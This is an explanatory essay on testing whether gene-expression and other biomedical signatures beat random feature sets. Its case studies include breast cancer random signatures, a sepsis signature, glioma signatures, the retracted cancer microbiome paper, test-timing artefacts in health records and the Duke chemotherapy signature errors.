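Researchers use a label-permutation test to rule out the possibility that the measurements carry no information about the outcome. They shuffle the outcomes among the patients, so that any remaining link between genes and disease is accidental. They then rerun the whole pipeline, including the feature selection, and record the AUROC. If they do this B times and r of the shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

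p = (1 + r)/(1 + B)

With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. Each shuffled run has to include its own search for genes. If researchers instead reuse the genes they chose using the true outcomes, only the real run benefits from the search, and the p-value comes out too small.

In a random-panel control, researchers leave the outcomes unchanged and draw many random sets of genes, each as large as the signature. They fit a model to each set using the same method and the same training patients, then score all the models on the same test patients. The p-value formula is the same, but r now counts the random panels that do at least as well as the signature.

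Suppose a disease changes the activity of 8,000 out of 10,000 genes, all by about the same amount. A random panel of ten genes will include about eight affected ones, so nearly every such panel predicts well. A signature of ten affected genes then passes the label-permutation test, because shuffling the labels breaks the link between genes and disease, but it fails the random-panel control. If the disease changes only ten of the 10,000 genes, a random panel has a 99% chance of containing none of them, and a signature that finds all ten passes both tests.

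### A laughter signature that predicts cancer survival

Many cancer studies have used a signature's link with survival as evidence that a biological mechanism matters in human cancer. Researchers study the mechanism in mice or cultured cells, derive a signature whose expression changes with it, and show that the signature predicts survival in patients.

*Prognostic signatures in breast cancer* (Ng, Weigelt and colleagues, 2012) describes how Venet and colleagues tested the last step in 2011 with three gene signatures unrelated to cancer. The first consisted of genes whose activity changes in blood cells when people laugh after a meal. The second was based on where skin cells are located on the body, and the third came from the brains of mice that had lost fights. All three predicted survival in 295 Dutch women with breast cancer, the group in which researchers had first followed up the 70-gene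 signature on a large scale.

For each set of genes, Venet and colleagues calculated the first principal component, split the patients at its median and compared the survival of the two halves. They did not fit anything to the survival data, so overfitting cannot explain the result. They also made a random set of the same size for each of 1,890 gene sets from a public database. Of the random sets, 77% predicted survival at p < 0.05, compared with 67% of the database's own sets. If random genes carried no information about survival, only about 5% of the random sets would have done so.

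"Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome" (Venet et al., 2011) compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Of the 47, 28 (60%) did not predict survival significantly better than random genes, and 11 did worse than the median random set. Larger sets did better, and more than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes predicted survival.

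Venet and colleagues found that the explanation was cell division, or proliferation. Fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, and thousands of genes change their activity when cells divide. They built a proliferation index from the 1% of genes whose activity most closely followed that of *PCNA*, a gene involved in copying DNA, across 36 normal tissues. In the Dutch tumours, 58% of the genes on the array correlated significantly with this index, so even a modest-sized random set of genes partly measures how fast the tumour is growing.

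To remove the effect of proliferation, they regressed each gene's expression on the index and kept only what the index did not explain. Most published and random signatures then lost nearly all their association with survival, although a few published ones still predicted it strongly. When they shuffled the index among the patients before removing it, the associations remained, so the adjustment procedure alone did not cause the loss. Deleting known cell-division genes from a signature was not enough to remove the effect of proliferation, because many of the other genes also correlated with the index.

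If a mechanism makes a cancer deadlier by speeding up cell division, adjusting the data for proliferation also removes the evidence for that mechanism. Venet and colleagues did not claim to have shown that proliferation drives breast cancer. They also did not claim that the published signatures are useless to doctors, and Ng and colleagues agree that a signature can help in the clinic without revealing anything about mechanism.

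### Objections and follow-ups

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* includes several objections to these results. One is that the three unrelated signatures predicted only weakly, with hazard ratios between 1.8 and 2.4. (A hazard ratio of 2 means that one group dies at twice the rate of the other.) This objection is fair, since the published signatures had a median hazard ratio of 3.8 in the same patients.

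Another objection is that Venet's team accepted an association in either direction, whereas a biological signature should specify whether high expression is good or bad. Requiring the right direction would halve the 77%, but the result would still be far above the rate expected by chance. The paper also objects that the team tried the three signatures on only one group of patients. That is true, but the team compared published and random signatures again in a second group and got similar results.

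*Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* (2019) gives a more optimistic reply, but its test addresses the wrong kind of chance. It reports an "empirical p-value" for each signature in Venet's collection, which later papers count as 48, and 40 passed. The researchers obtained these p-values by shuffling the patients' labels (a label-permutation test). The result confirms that most of the signatures carry information about survival, which Venet and colleagues had not disputed, but it does not show whether random genes carry as much.

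Goh and Wong (2018), in *Why breast cancer signatures are no better than random signatures explained*, call the problem "random signature superiority". They find that in breast cancer it is closely linked to the signatures' size and the number of proliferation genes they contain. They consider it impossible to eliminate the effect completely, because nearly every gene correlates with proliferation to some extent. They also find the problem in other diseases, most strongly in other cancers and less severely in diseases without excessive cell division.

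Proliferation does not always explain why random gene sets predict survival. In *Association between expression of random gene sets and survival*, Shimoni (2018) repeated the analysis on 34 datasets from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American collection of tumour data. Random sets of 64 genes predicted survival more often than expected in 17 of the datasets, and removing a proliferation index eliminated the excess in only two of these. Another seven datasets had fewer successful random sets than expected, so we cannot assume that random genes will predict survival well in every cancer.

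Shimoni suggests that many datasets mix different diseases. If two types of tumour differ in both survival and the activity of thousands of genes, random genes will separate the patients by type and so predict survival. Brain tumours fit this explanation well. In glioblastoma, 7% of random gene sets predicted survival, compared with 80% in lower-grade gliomas, which are themselves a mixture, and 99% when the dataset combined the two.

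Manjang, Tripathi and colleagues (2021), in *Prognostic gene expression signatures of breast cancer*, tried to exclude the signatures' biology from the random sets. For each of the 48 signatures, they deleted its genes from the data, then all genes that a standard database assigns to the same biological processes, and finally 664 genes linked to proliferation. They drew 1,000 random sets from the remaining genes. For every signature, some of these sets still predicted survival, and the researchers called those sets surrogates. They concluded that none of the signatures has a sensible biological meaning.

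Random genes can pass this control more easily than they can pass Venet's, because a random set counts as a surrogate if its own p-value is significant, even if the published signature predicts much better. The researchers estimate that a typical signature has about 10^241 surrogates before they remove the related processes, but this mainly reflects the number of ways to choose 100 genes from 10,000, and even 3% of that number is astronomically large. The deletions also depend on how the database classifies genes, and a gene's expression can closely track cell division even if the database doesn't list the gene under that heading. *Limitations of Explainability for Established Prognostic Biomarkers of Prostate Cancer* applies the same procedure to 32 prostate cancer signatures, with the same result.

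Random genes sometimes do worse under a stricter procedure. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reports a 36-gene signature derived from 225 candidate genes. The researchers repeated the same steps on random sets of 225 genes to generate more than five million random signatures. Only 1,138, fewer than one in 4,000, predicted survival in all three of the first test cohorts, and none did so in a fourth after correction for the number of tests. The real signature did better than most of the random ones, which is evidence that its genes are not arbitrary.

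### A perfect sepsis signature that random genes can match

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors mostly need to recognise it in patients who are already very ill, because injuries, major surgery and other conditions can cause the same symptoms. Many studies nonetheless test their signatures by comparing septic patients with healthy volunteers.

Kolev, Naskinova and colleagues (2026), in *What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show*, built a signature in this way and ran both tests on it. They started with blood samples from 242 patients with sepsis and 42 healthy volunteers, using only the 9,983 genes that were also measured in their validation data. They kept the 300 genes with the largest t-statistics, then used a lasso for yes-or-no outcomes to select ten. They fixed the model and applied it to 28 patients with septic shock and 25 healthy volunteers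 from another study that used a different array. The AUROC was 1.000, meaning that every patient scored higher than every volunteer.

Kolev and colleagues also tested how well the signature distinguished sepsis from other critical illness, using 75 intensive-care patients without an infection. For the main estimate, they scored each patient with a model trained on other people. Their results for the two comparisons were as follows:

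| | Sepsis v. healthy volunteers | Sepsis v. other intensive-care patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the selected genes | 1.000 | 0.73 |
| Average AUROC with shuffled outcomes | 0.514 | 0.515 |
| Shuffled runs that did at least as well | 0 of 1,000 | 3 of 1,000 |
| Average AUROC of random ten-gene panels | 0.960 | 0.659 |
| Random panels that did at least as well | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| The same, drawn only from the 300 preselected genes | 67.6% | 15.8% |
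| AUROC of age and sex alone | 0.884 | 0.542 |

The signature passes the label-permutation test in both comparisons (p = 0.001 and 0.004) but fails the random-panel control in both (p = 0.125 and 0.071). It fails the control because 83.3% of the genes differed significantly between septic and healthy people. Ten random genes include about eight of these on average, and the chance of including none is about one in 60 million.

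The shuffled runs also suggest that gene differences between septic and healthy people are widespread. If a score had nothing to do with sepsis, its AUROC in a group of 53 people would typically fall within about 0.08 of 0.5. The AUROCs from the shuffled runs varied about three times as much, with a standard deviation of 0.248. So many genes differ that a model trained on shuffled labels will often separate the two groups, though which group scores higher is random.

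Random panels did at least as well as the selected panel more often when both contained more genes. The researchers repeated the comparison with healthy volunteers at several panel sizes, using a selected panel of the same size each time. The share of random panels that did at least as well was 4.4% with five genes, 12.5% with ten, 26.9% with 20 and 47.9% with 50.

The ten selected genes may be better than random ones despite the p-value of 0.125, but the study was too small to confirm it. They scored perfectly and beat seven out of eight random panels, but could only tie with the rest, which also scored perfectly. Kolev and colleagues calculate that with 25 healthy volunteers, a perfect result shows only that the true AUROC is probably at least 0.887, which is below the random panels' average of 0.960. In the comparison with other intensive-care patients, where there was more room for improvement,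 the selected genes did somewhat better than the average random panel.

The ceiling also affects how to calculate the p-value. *A Simple but Highly Effective Approach to Evaluate the Prognostic Performance* recommends a Z-test, which measures how many standard deviations a signature lies above the average random set. For the sepsis signature this is only 0.63, which would give a p-value of about 0.26, twice the value from counting. The Z-test assumes that the random scores follow a bell curve, but here many are bunched just below 1. Counting the panels avoids this assumption.

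The selected genes were also unstable. Kolev and colleagues repeated the whole selection on 200 bootstrap resamples. The resulting signatures had a median of six genes and included 109 different genes in total. *S100A8*, the gene with the largest weight in the original model, reappeared in only 41.5% of the signatures. Yet the AUROC in the validation data was 1.000 in 199 of the 200 runs, because most panels can separate the classes.

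The choice of comparison group mattered more than the choice of genes. In the validation data, the septic patients were on average 18 years older than the volunteers, and 32% were women, compared with 80% of the volunteers. A model that used only age and sex therefore reached an AUROC of 0.884. The intensive-care patients without an infection were similar to the septic patients in age and sex, and matching the two groups more closely left the signature's AUROC at 0.733.

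An AUROC of 0.73 means that the model ranks septic patients above other critically ill patients more often than not, but the model would be of little use to a doctor. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, it classified 70 of the 75 patients without an infection as septic, because it had learned to tell sick people from healthy ones and these patients were also critically ill. Part of the 0.73 could also come from differences in severity, which the public data do not record. No one has yet tested the result in a second group of intensive-care patients.

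### Where the random genes should come from

The sepsis results depend heavily on the pool from which the random panels are drawn. In *Evaluating a Glioma Transcriptomic Signature Against a Clinical Reference Model*, Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026) examine this choice with their own signature. They screened 17,544 genes in 404 Chinese patients with glioma, kept the 200 most strongly associated with survival, and used a penalised regression to select 20. They tested the signature on 222 patients from the same Chinese project and 664 from The Cancer Genome Atlas, dropping three genes that were missing from the Atlas data.

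The signature's C-index was about 0.80 in the Chinese test group and 0.82 in the American data, which many papers would report as a success. The researchers then drew 1,000 random sets of 20 genes from the other 180 candidates. The signature passed this control in the Chinese test group, where only 1.5% of the random sets matched it, but failed in the American data, where 15.4% did. In the American data, 99.2% of the random sets had a C-index above 0.75.

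Yasar and colleagues also varied the pool that the random sets came from while keeping the signature the same. In the American data, the p-value was 0.473 when the pool was the top 100 genes, 0.154 with the top 200 and 0.129 with the top 500. A smaller pool makes the control harder to pass because its genes are better predictors. Yasar and colleagues argue that the random sets should always come from the candidates available to the selection method. They think sets drawn from the whole genome would contain so many weak genes that almost any screened signature would beat them.

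They did not run the whole-genome comparison, and it may be harder to pass than they expect. In their data, 8,906 of the 17,544 genes were associated with survival, so a random set of 20 would include about ten survival-associated genes. The sepsis signature failed even against panels drawn from all the available genes.

Comparing a signature with random sets from the whole genome tests whether the entire procedure, including the initial screen, finds better genes than an arbitrary choice. Comparing it with random sets from the candidates tests only whether the final step improves on the screen. If a signature beats the genome-wide sets but not the candidate sets, this is evidence that the candidates as a group are informative, but not that the final 20 genes are the important ones. Studies should report both comparisons, or at least state which pool they used.

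At least one published glioma signature had undergone the genome-wide version of this test, although Yasar and colleagues write that they found none that had been tested in the same way. *Ion channel gene expression predicts survival in glioma patients* compares an 18-gene signature with 1,000 random gene sets from the whole genome. The signature did significantly better in all of the validation cohorts, though only just in one of them (p = 0.045).

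Random genes probably do well in glioma because the data mix tumour types. The American data combine glioblastoma with lower-grade gliomas, the combination in which Shimoni found that 99% of random sets predicted survival. The signature did much worse within a single type, with its C-index falling to 0.629 in Chinese test patients whose tumours had no *IDH* mutation. The signature's score also had a correlation of 0.72 with a proliferation index, although none of its 20 genes is a standard proliferation gene.

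The signature largely repeats what doctors already know from a tumour's grade and *IDH* status. In the Chinese test group, a model based on clinical information had a C-index of 0.800, compared with 0.801 for the signature. The difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.032 to +0.035. Akgüller's ten-gene panel separates glioblastoma from lower-grade gliomas, so random panels would probably do well at that too.

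Yasar and colleagues searched the titles, abstracts and keywords of 515 records on glioma signatures and found that only five (1.0%) mentioned a comparison with a clinical model. Four of those five were about medical images, not gene signatures. By contrast, 51.3% of the records mentioned a nomogram, a chart for calculating an individual patient's risk, though only 8.7% mentioned checking whether predicted risks match observed ones. The search would have missed comparisons that appear only in the full text, and it did not count random-panel controls.

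### Random features in 30 datasets

Neekhra, Gupta and Chakrabarti (2025) report in *On the (In)Significance of Feature Selection in High-Dimensional Datasets* that random subsets containing 0.02% to 1% of the features match or beat both the full set and the subsets chosen by feature selection in 28 of 30 datasets. Most of the datasets contain gene expression from tumours, but some contain text, images or chemical data. The researchers conclude that any arbitrary set of features is as good as any other.

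The figure of 28 comes from comparing random subsets with all the features, not with selected ones. The researchers trained random forests on subsets of 83 sizes, with up to 2,000 features, and averaged 20 random draws for each size. If a few hundred random genes do as well as 50,000, the dataset has a lot of redundancy, but a good selection method might still do better than both the random subsets and the full set.

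The definition of a match is also generous, because it includes results up to 5% below those of the full set. In the paper's table, random subsets equalled or beat the full set in 15 datasets and came within 5% in another 13. In some datasets, getting that close took more than 1% of the features. In one dataset of individual lung cells, it took about 1,200 genes, or 3.6%.

The result also depends on the performance measure. When the researchers trained models on one lung cancer dataset and tested them on another, models using 200 random features had about the same AUROC as those using all 54,675, but no random subset they tried matched the full set's accuracy.

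The paper compares random features with published selections in only six cases. In five of these, the random set was the same size as the published one, and the published features won every time:

| Dataset | Features | Accuracy, published set | Accuracy, random set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many cancer types | 50 | 95.6% | 87.2% | 8.4 points |
| Leukaemia | 35 | 86% | 79% | 7 points |
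| Leukaemia | 51 | 98.6% | 86% | 12.6 points |
| Leukaemia | 51 | 99.4% | 86% | 13.4 points |
| Lung | 5 | 67.9% | 58.6% | 9.3 points |

In the sixth case, 100 random features came within a point of 500 published ones, which does support the claim.

The gap narrows when Neekhra and colleagues combine several models, each trained on a different random subset. The comparison is then no longer between equal numbers of features, since nine models with 50 features each can use up to 450, compared with 50 in a published set. The published sets still did better in four of the five cases in the table. When each model used about 1% of the features, the combination beat the published set in two of the five cases.

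These differences also call for caution. The leukaemia dataset has only 72 patients, so a test set of a fifth of them has about 15, and a 13-point gap amounts to two patients. If the original researchers chose their features using patients who were later in the test set, the published accuracies are also too high.

The paper is inconsistent about which two datasets were the exceptions. The main table lists Dexter, a collection of news stories, and Madelon, an artificial dataset, but the text and supplementary figures give Dexter and Dorothea, a dataset for predicting which compounds bind to a protein. The total is 28 either way. It makes sense that Dexter was an exception, because the task is to find stories about corporate acquisitions and most words in a story are unrelated to that. Random features do well only where the information is spread across many features, as it often is in comparisons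 of tumours with normal tissue.

### What a failed control leaves open

If random panels of the same size predict the outcome as well as a signature does, the signature's accuracy gives us no reason to single out its genes. The information about the outcome is spread across many genes, which undermines any claim that only the selected ones matter. The usual story about what each gene does in the disease also becomes much less persuasive, since a researcher could tell a similar story about many of the random panels.

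The selected genes may still be important. Suppose an infection switches on one gene, which then changes the activity of 8,000 others. The first gene may predict infection no better than the others do. A signature that includes it would then fail the random-panel control despite containing the most important gene in the process. Manjang and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that breast cancer signatures have no sensible biological meaning. Their results show that predicting survival is not enough to establish such a meaning, but other experiments might establish it.

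Beating random features does not show that the chosen features have biological meaning either. For example, the five proteins that broke down in the patients' stored blood would beat almost any random panel of proteins from the same samples.

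## Features that describe how the data were collected

The five proteins that broke down in the freezer can pass stability checks, error control and the random-panel control even though they are unrelated to the disease. They are artefacts, which are features that predict the outcome in a dataset because of how people chose or processed the samples or cared for the patients. Age and sex differences between septic patients and healthy volunteers could likewise improve the sepsis signature's predictions.

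Internal validation misses artefacts because, like stability checks, it reuses the same dataset. Suppose a study has equal numbers of patients and controls, and the laboratory ran 90% of the patients' samples on machine A and 90% of the controls' samples on machine B. If one protein always reads higher on machine A, a classifier that uses it is 90% accurate. The held-out samples in cross-validation have the same imbalance, so the estimated accuracy stays at about 90%. At a hospital with only one machine, the classifier's accuracy would fall to 50%.

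An analysis can also produce a false result from properly collected samples if the researchers use data from the test patients to choose the features. Correct cross-validation does expose this error.

### Choosing features before cross-validation

Selection leakage means choosing features using data from all the patients before cross-validating, as van 't Veer's team did with the 70 genes. *K-fold cross-validation*, a set of Stanford course notes, presents this as the wrong way to cross-validate. It refers students to a demonstration in *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman. They simulated 50 samples in two equal classes, with 5,000 features unrelated to the class, so any classifier would be wrong half of the time on new samples. They kept the 100 features most correlated with the class across all 50 samples, then cross-validated a classifier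 that assigns each sample to the class of its nearest neighbour. The average cross-validation error over 50 simulations was 3%.

With 50 samples, a noise feature typically has a correlation of about 0.14 with the class, positive or negative, and the 100 most strongly correlated of 5,000 such features all have correlations stronger than roughly 0.33 in either direction. The five samples held out in each round contributed to those correlations, so they tend to fit the same pattern as the other 45. If researchers choose the 100 features again in each round, using only the 45 training samples, the chosen features are unrelated to the classes of the five held-out samples, and the error returns to about 50%.

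Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, measured this bias on two well-known cancer datasets. One had 62 samples of colon tissue (40 tumours and 22 normal) with 2,000 genes, and the other had 72 leukaemia samples of two types with 7,129 genes. They used forward selection to build a classifier and estimated its error in two ways. For the internal estimate, they held out one sample at a time but kept the genes chosen using all the samples. For the external estimate, they repeated the selection in each of ten rounds.

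| | Internal estimate, three genes | External estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Colon | 6.5% | about 15% |
| Leukaemia | 0% | about 5% |

They then shuffled the labels of the colon samples 20 times and repeated the selection with another method, recursive feature elimination. With 128 genes, the internal estimate of the error was close to zero, even though the labels were meaningless. The external estimates were between 40% and 45%, which is about right for a useless classifier on these samples, since guessing "tumour" and "normal" in their true proportions would be wrong 46% of the time.

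A label-permutation test like this one detects selection leakage if it repeats the researchers' steps exactly, including any mistakes. If the error rate on the permuted labels is far below chance, information about the labels has leaked into the evaluation.

The size of the bias depends on how hard the samples are to classify. Ambroise and McLachlan note that six of the colon samples may have been mislabeled, and the bias almost disappeared when they removed these samples. They find this unsurprising, because almost any set of genes will do well once the difficult samples are gone.

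The practice continued after the warning. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* (2006) cites nine publications whose results still contained this bias. It also describes a milder form, in which researchers rank the genes on the training data alone but use the validation data to choose among the resulting gene sets. *A Case Study* shows how researchers can be tempted into such practices. A researcher with 150 samples and about 10,000 features wanted an accuracy of at least 80%, but a broad search with feature selection inside the cross-validation reached just under 60%.

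A noise feature selected because of leakage does not help prediction for new patients, even at the hospital where the data were collected, so it cannot be defended as locally useful in the way other artefacts might be. But leakage does not imply that every selected gene is noise. A colon classifier with a true error of 15% is still much better than calling every sample a tumour, which would be wrong 35% of the time.

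### Microbes that were not in the tumours

Data processing can create a false signal that correct cross-validation will not detect. When a laboratory sequences the DNA of a tumour, it also sequences the DNA of any microbes in the sample. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (2020), Poore, Knight and colleagues looked for microbial sequences in Cancer Genome Atlas data from 33 types of cancer. They reported distinct microbial signatures in tissue and blood for most major types. Many of their classifiers were between 95% and 100% accurate, and the study helped launch the company Micronoma.

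Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) became suspicious because many of the selected microbes made no sense in human disease, including organisms known only from the sea, plants or extreme environments. In their reanalysis, *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, they found two separate errors.

The first error inflated the counts. Poore's team discarded the sequences that matched the human genome and compared the rest with a database of microbial genomes. But the filtering missed an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human sequences per sample in the three cancers that Gihawi and colleagues checked. Many draft bacterial genomes contain human DNA mislabelled as bacterial, so the remaining human sequences matched them. In bladder cancer, the original data contained an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* sequences per sample, whereas the reanalysis found 36.

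To confirm the cause, Gihawi and colleagues compared sequences from one bladder tumour with a database that contained only *Streptococcus* genomes. About 1.4 million pairs of sequences matched, and 98% of those also matched human DNA. When they added the human genome to the database, *Streptococcus* matches fell to 10,792.

The second error is more surprising, because it gave predictive power to microbes that were almost entirely absent from the data. Samples in the Atlas come from many laboratories, so Poore's team normalised the counts, meaning that they adjusted them to remove technical differences. The adjusted values then differed between cancer types even where the original counts were all zero:

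- *Hepandensovirus*, a shrimp virus, was the most important feature for identifying adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland. Only one of the 17,625 samples contained any of its sequences, and that sample had a different cancer. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 adrenal tumours had the identical value 3.078874655. Only 77 other samples had a value that low.
- *Mulikevirus* was the most important feature for separating head and neck tumours from normal tissue. None of the 906 head and neck samples contained it. After normalisation, the 70 normal samples had lower values than nearly all of the tumours.
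- *Thiorhodospira* was the top feature for separating one type of kidney tumour from normal tissue. Seven of the 92 samples had a single sequence each, four of them tumours and three normal, and the rest had none.

Gihawi and colleagues then tested how well classifiers could identify cancer types from this tagging alone. They selected samples and microbes for which every original count was zero, replaced the zeros with the normalised values, and ran the original code on 12,803 tumours and 66 microbes. Across 32 cancer types, the classifiers detected a median of 94% of tumours of the target type and rejected a median of 90% of the others. For 14 of the 32 types, they did at least as well as the published classifiers. A table of zeros contains no information about cancer, so all of this accuracy must have come from the normalisation.

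Poore's team could have run the same check before publication. Another simple check is to look at the original counts of each top-ranked feature before interpreting it.

#### The reply and the retraction

The original researchers defend their conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They point out that they never gave the normalisation procedure the cancer types. They also trained separate classifiers for each sequencing centre, using either the original or the normalised counts, and the two versions had equivalent AUROCs and ranked the microbes similarly. They found human contamination in only about 1% of the genomes in their databases, and object that the critics used a more complete human genome that did not exist in 2020.

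Normalisation can still reveal the cancer type when no one supplies it. Suppose one centre sequenced most of the adrenal tumours, and the procedure adjusts each centre's values by a different amount. A column of zeros would then hold a different value for each centre, which would identify the centre and so the likely cancer. This pattern would disappear when researchers analyse each centre separately, which could explain how both teams obtained their results. This is only a possible explanation, since Gihawi and colleagues could not establish which step went wrong.

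The comparison within centres is good evidence that normalisation did not produce all of the signal. It is weaker evidence that the signal came from microbes, because human DNA inflated the original counts, and contamination can differ between cancer types at the same centre. The objection about newer tools is a fair defence of the researchers' conduct, but it does not make the counts more accurate.

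*Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (Retraction Watch, 2024) reports that other papers had cited it 610 times. According to the retraction notice, only "some of the findings" are affected, and the conclusions based on them are no longer supported. *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that Knight accepted the retraction but maintained that the paper's main conclusions are true.

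More than a dozen studies had reused the data. One reported a 15-microbe signature for breast cancer survival, and its model included *Methanothermus*, which lives in deep-sea hydrothermal vents. In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew a study of prognosis and drug response after they could not reproduce its results with an updated method. Another journal issued an *Expression of Concern* (2024) about a study of adrenocortical carcinoma. Agreement between these studies would have been poor evidence of replication, because they all started from the same faulty table.

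Later surveys support a much narrower claim. Gihawi, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *The landscape of microbial associations in human cancer*, examined 8,908 patients with 22 types of cancer and found clearly distinct microbes only in colorectal tumours. Dohlman, Mjelle and colleagues (2026), in *Biodiversity and biogeography of the multi-kingdom cancer microbiome*, examined 16,369 tumours. They found real microbial communities in tumours of the mouth and digestive tract, but in most cancer types they could not distinguish the microbes from background contamination. The two surveys drew on the same British sequencing project, so they are not fully independent.

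Dohlman and colleagues also ran proper controls, mixing known amounts of microbial and human DNA in the laboratory and including samples with no added DNA. Skin microbes such as *Cutibacterium acnes* turned up even in these blanks, so finding them in a tumour proves little. They also scored each species by how evenly it appeared across cancer types, because a laboratory contaminant should appear in all of them at similar rates. This score would miss a contaminant that affected only one cancer type, for example because a single hospital had collected all of those tumours.

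*Setting higher standards for reports of microbial species in human cancers* (Salzberg, Chia and colleagues, 2026) lists sampling, storage, handling and processing as possible sources of stray microbial DNA. If any of these differed between patient groups, it could produce a signature that is stable and accurate in one dataset. The signature would help at a given site only if the site kept treating the groups' samples differently. A hospital cannot do this for new patients it wants to diagnose, because it does not yet know which group they belong to.

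### The hour of a blood test

Health records contain another kind of artefact because they document what doctors did as well as patients' health. A laboratory result exists only if someone ordered the test, and doctors order more tests for patients who worry them. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied this effect in 669,452 patients, all those treated at two Boston hospitals in one year apart from a few exclusions. They used 272 types of laboratory test to predict whether each patient would be alive three years later.

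Whether a test had been ordered, regardless of its result, was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests, after adjustment for age, sex and race. An order was associated with a higher risk of death for most of these tests and a lower risk for 22, including cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors often order at routine check-ups.

White blood cell counts show how misleading this can be. Of patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one. Doctors seldom order tests in the middle of the night unless the patient is ill, so the hour is associated with survival without affecting it. The time between tests is related to survival in a similar way. Survival was 78.9% among patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test, but more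 than 95% among those with an abnormal count at least a year after theirs.

For each test, Agniel and colleagues next compared a model that used the result with one that used the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind. For 36 of the 210 tests with enough data, neither model predicted survival better than age, sex and race did. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of the other 174, which is 68% of those tests and 56% of all 210. Some of timing's predictive value may be biological, because certain blood values rise and fall over the day.

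A selection method that receives raw hospital records can easily choose features that describe how the data were collected, such as the number of tests or an indicator that a value is missing. A reader may then take the name of the test as a clue to the disease. The rule for including patients can also introduce the problem. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Those in a class for severe illness had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients. A study that accepts only patients with plenty of data will therefore include too many sick ones.

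The appropriate check is to compare the full model with one trained only on the pattern of test orders, without any results. If the two perform about equally well, the test results add little to the full model's performance. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) applies a version of this check to a model that uses 39 laboratory values. It acknowledges that doctors often order tests because they already suspect a problem. The paper fills in missing values before making predictions but notes that the model can still partly detect which ones were missing, so it includes control analyses to measure how much this contributes.

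The defence of artefacts is strong here. Agniel and colleagues argue against treating the pattern of test orders as noise, because it reflects a doctor's judgement that may not appear anywhere else in the record. For 127 of the 210 tests, a model that used both timing and results did better than a model that used either alone. They also warn that such a model might work only at the hospitals where they built it. If a hospital began testing every inpatient at 4 am, the hour of a test would no longer indicate which patients doctors were worried about, even though the patients' biology had not changed.

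### Sepsis alerts that follow the doctor

A model's reliance on doctors' decisions is a greater problem when the model is supposed to warn doctors. Sepsis alert software, for example, monitors hospital records and flags patients who may be developing sepsis. If its inputs include orders for antibiotics or blood cultures, it may flag patients because a doctor already suspects an infection.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics early for 80 of them and for 90 of the other 900. An alert triggered by these orders would detect 80% of the cases and have an AUROC of 0.85, which looks respectable. But it would give doctors no new information, and it would miss all 20 patients they had overlooked, the only ones a warning could have helped.

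An early version of a widely used American sepsis alert, made by the records company Epic, included antibiotic orders among its inputs. Wong and colleagues tested the alert at the University of Michigan's hospital and in 2021 reported an AUROC of 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had given. Their result does not show how much of the difference came from the antibiotic orders, because the patients and the definition of sepsis also differed.

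To expose the problem, researchers should count only the predictions the alert makes before the first order for antibiotics or cultures. An alert that depends on those orders will then lose much of its accuracy. It could still be useful for other purposes, such as estimating how many beds a hospital will need, where it doesn't matter if the information came from a doctor.

### The Duke chemotherapy signatures

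Mistakes in handling data can also attach the wrong gene names or outcomes to a signature. In 2006, Anil Potti and colleagues at Duke University described a way to predict which chemotherapy drugs would work for a patient. They compared the laboratory-grown cancer cells most sensitive to a drug with those most resistant, selected the genes that differed most, and used them to build a model to predict how patients would respond.

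Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, tried to reproduce the results from the published data. Because the papers described the methods poorly, they had to work backwards from the figures and gene lists. They found errors in each of the signatures they examined in detail:

- For doxorubicin, the Duke team reported 23 sensitive patients and 99 resistant ones, but the original source had 94 sensitive and 28 resistant. The labels of the training cells were reversed as well. Only 84 of the 122 test samples were distinct, and some appeared as both sensitive and resistant.
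- For cisplatin, the published gene list was off by one row, so nearly every name belonged to the gene next to the right one.
- For temozolomide, the published figure was a copy of the one for cisplatin.
- In a breast cancer study of two drug combinations, the laboratory had processed all the samples for one combination after all those for the other, and on a different scanner. Differences between the treatments were therefore impossible to separate from differences between the runs.

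The cisplatin list is the most relevant to using signatures as explanations. After correcting for the shifted row, Baggerly and Coombes reproduced 41 of the 45 entries with the Duke team's own software. The other four entries were for three DNA repair genes, including *ERCC1* and *ERCC4*. A paper on the signature had cited these genes as a biological reason to believe in it, because cancer cells can resist cisplatin by repairing their DNA. The software had not selected any of the four entries, and two were not on the array that supplied the data.

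In the breast cancer study, the best single-drug predictor had a published AUROC of 0.943. When Baggerly and Coombes reconstructed the predictions as closely as they could, they got an AUROC of 0.348, which is worse than guessing. They also tried the approach without the errors they had found, and the results were no better than chance.

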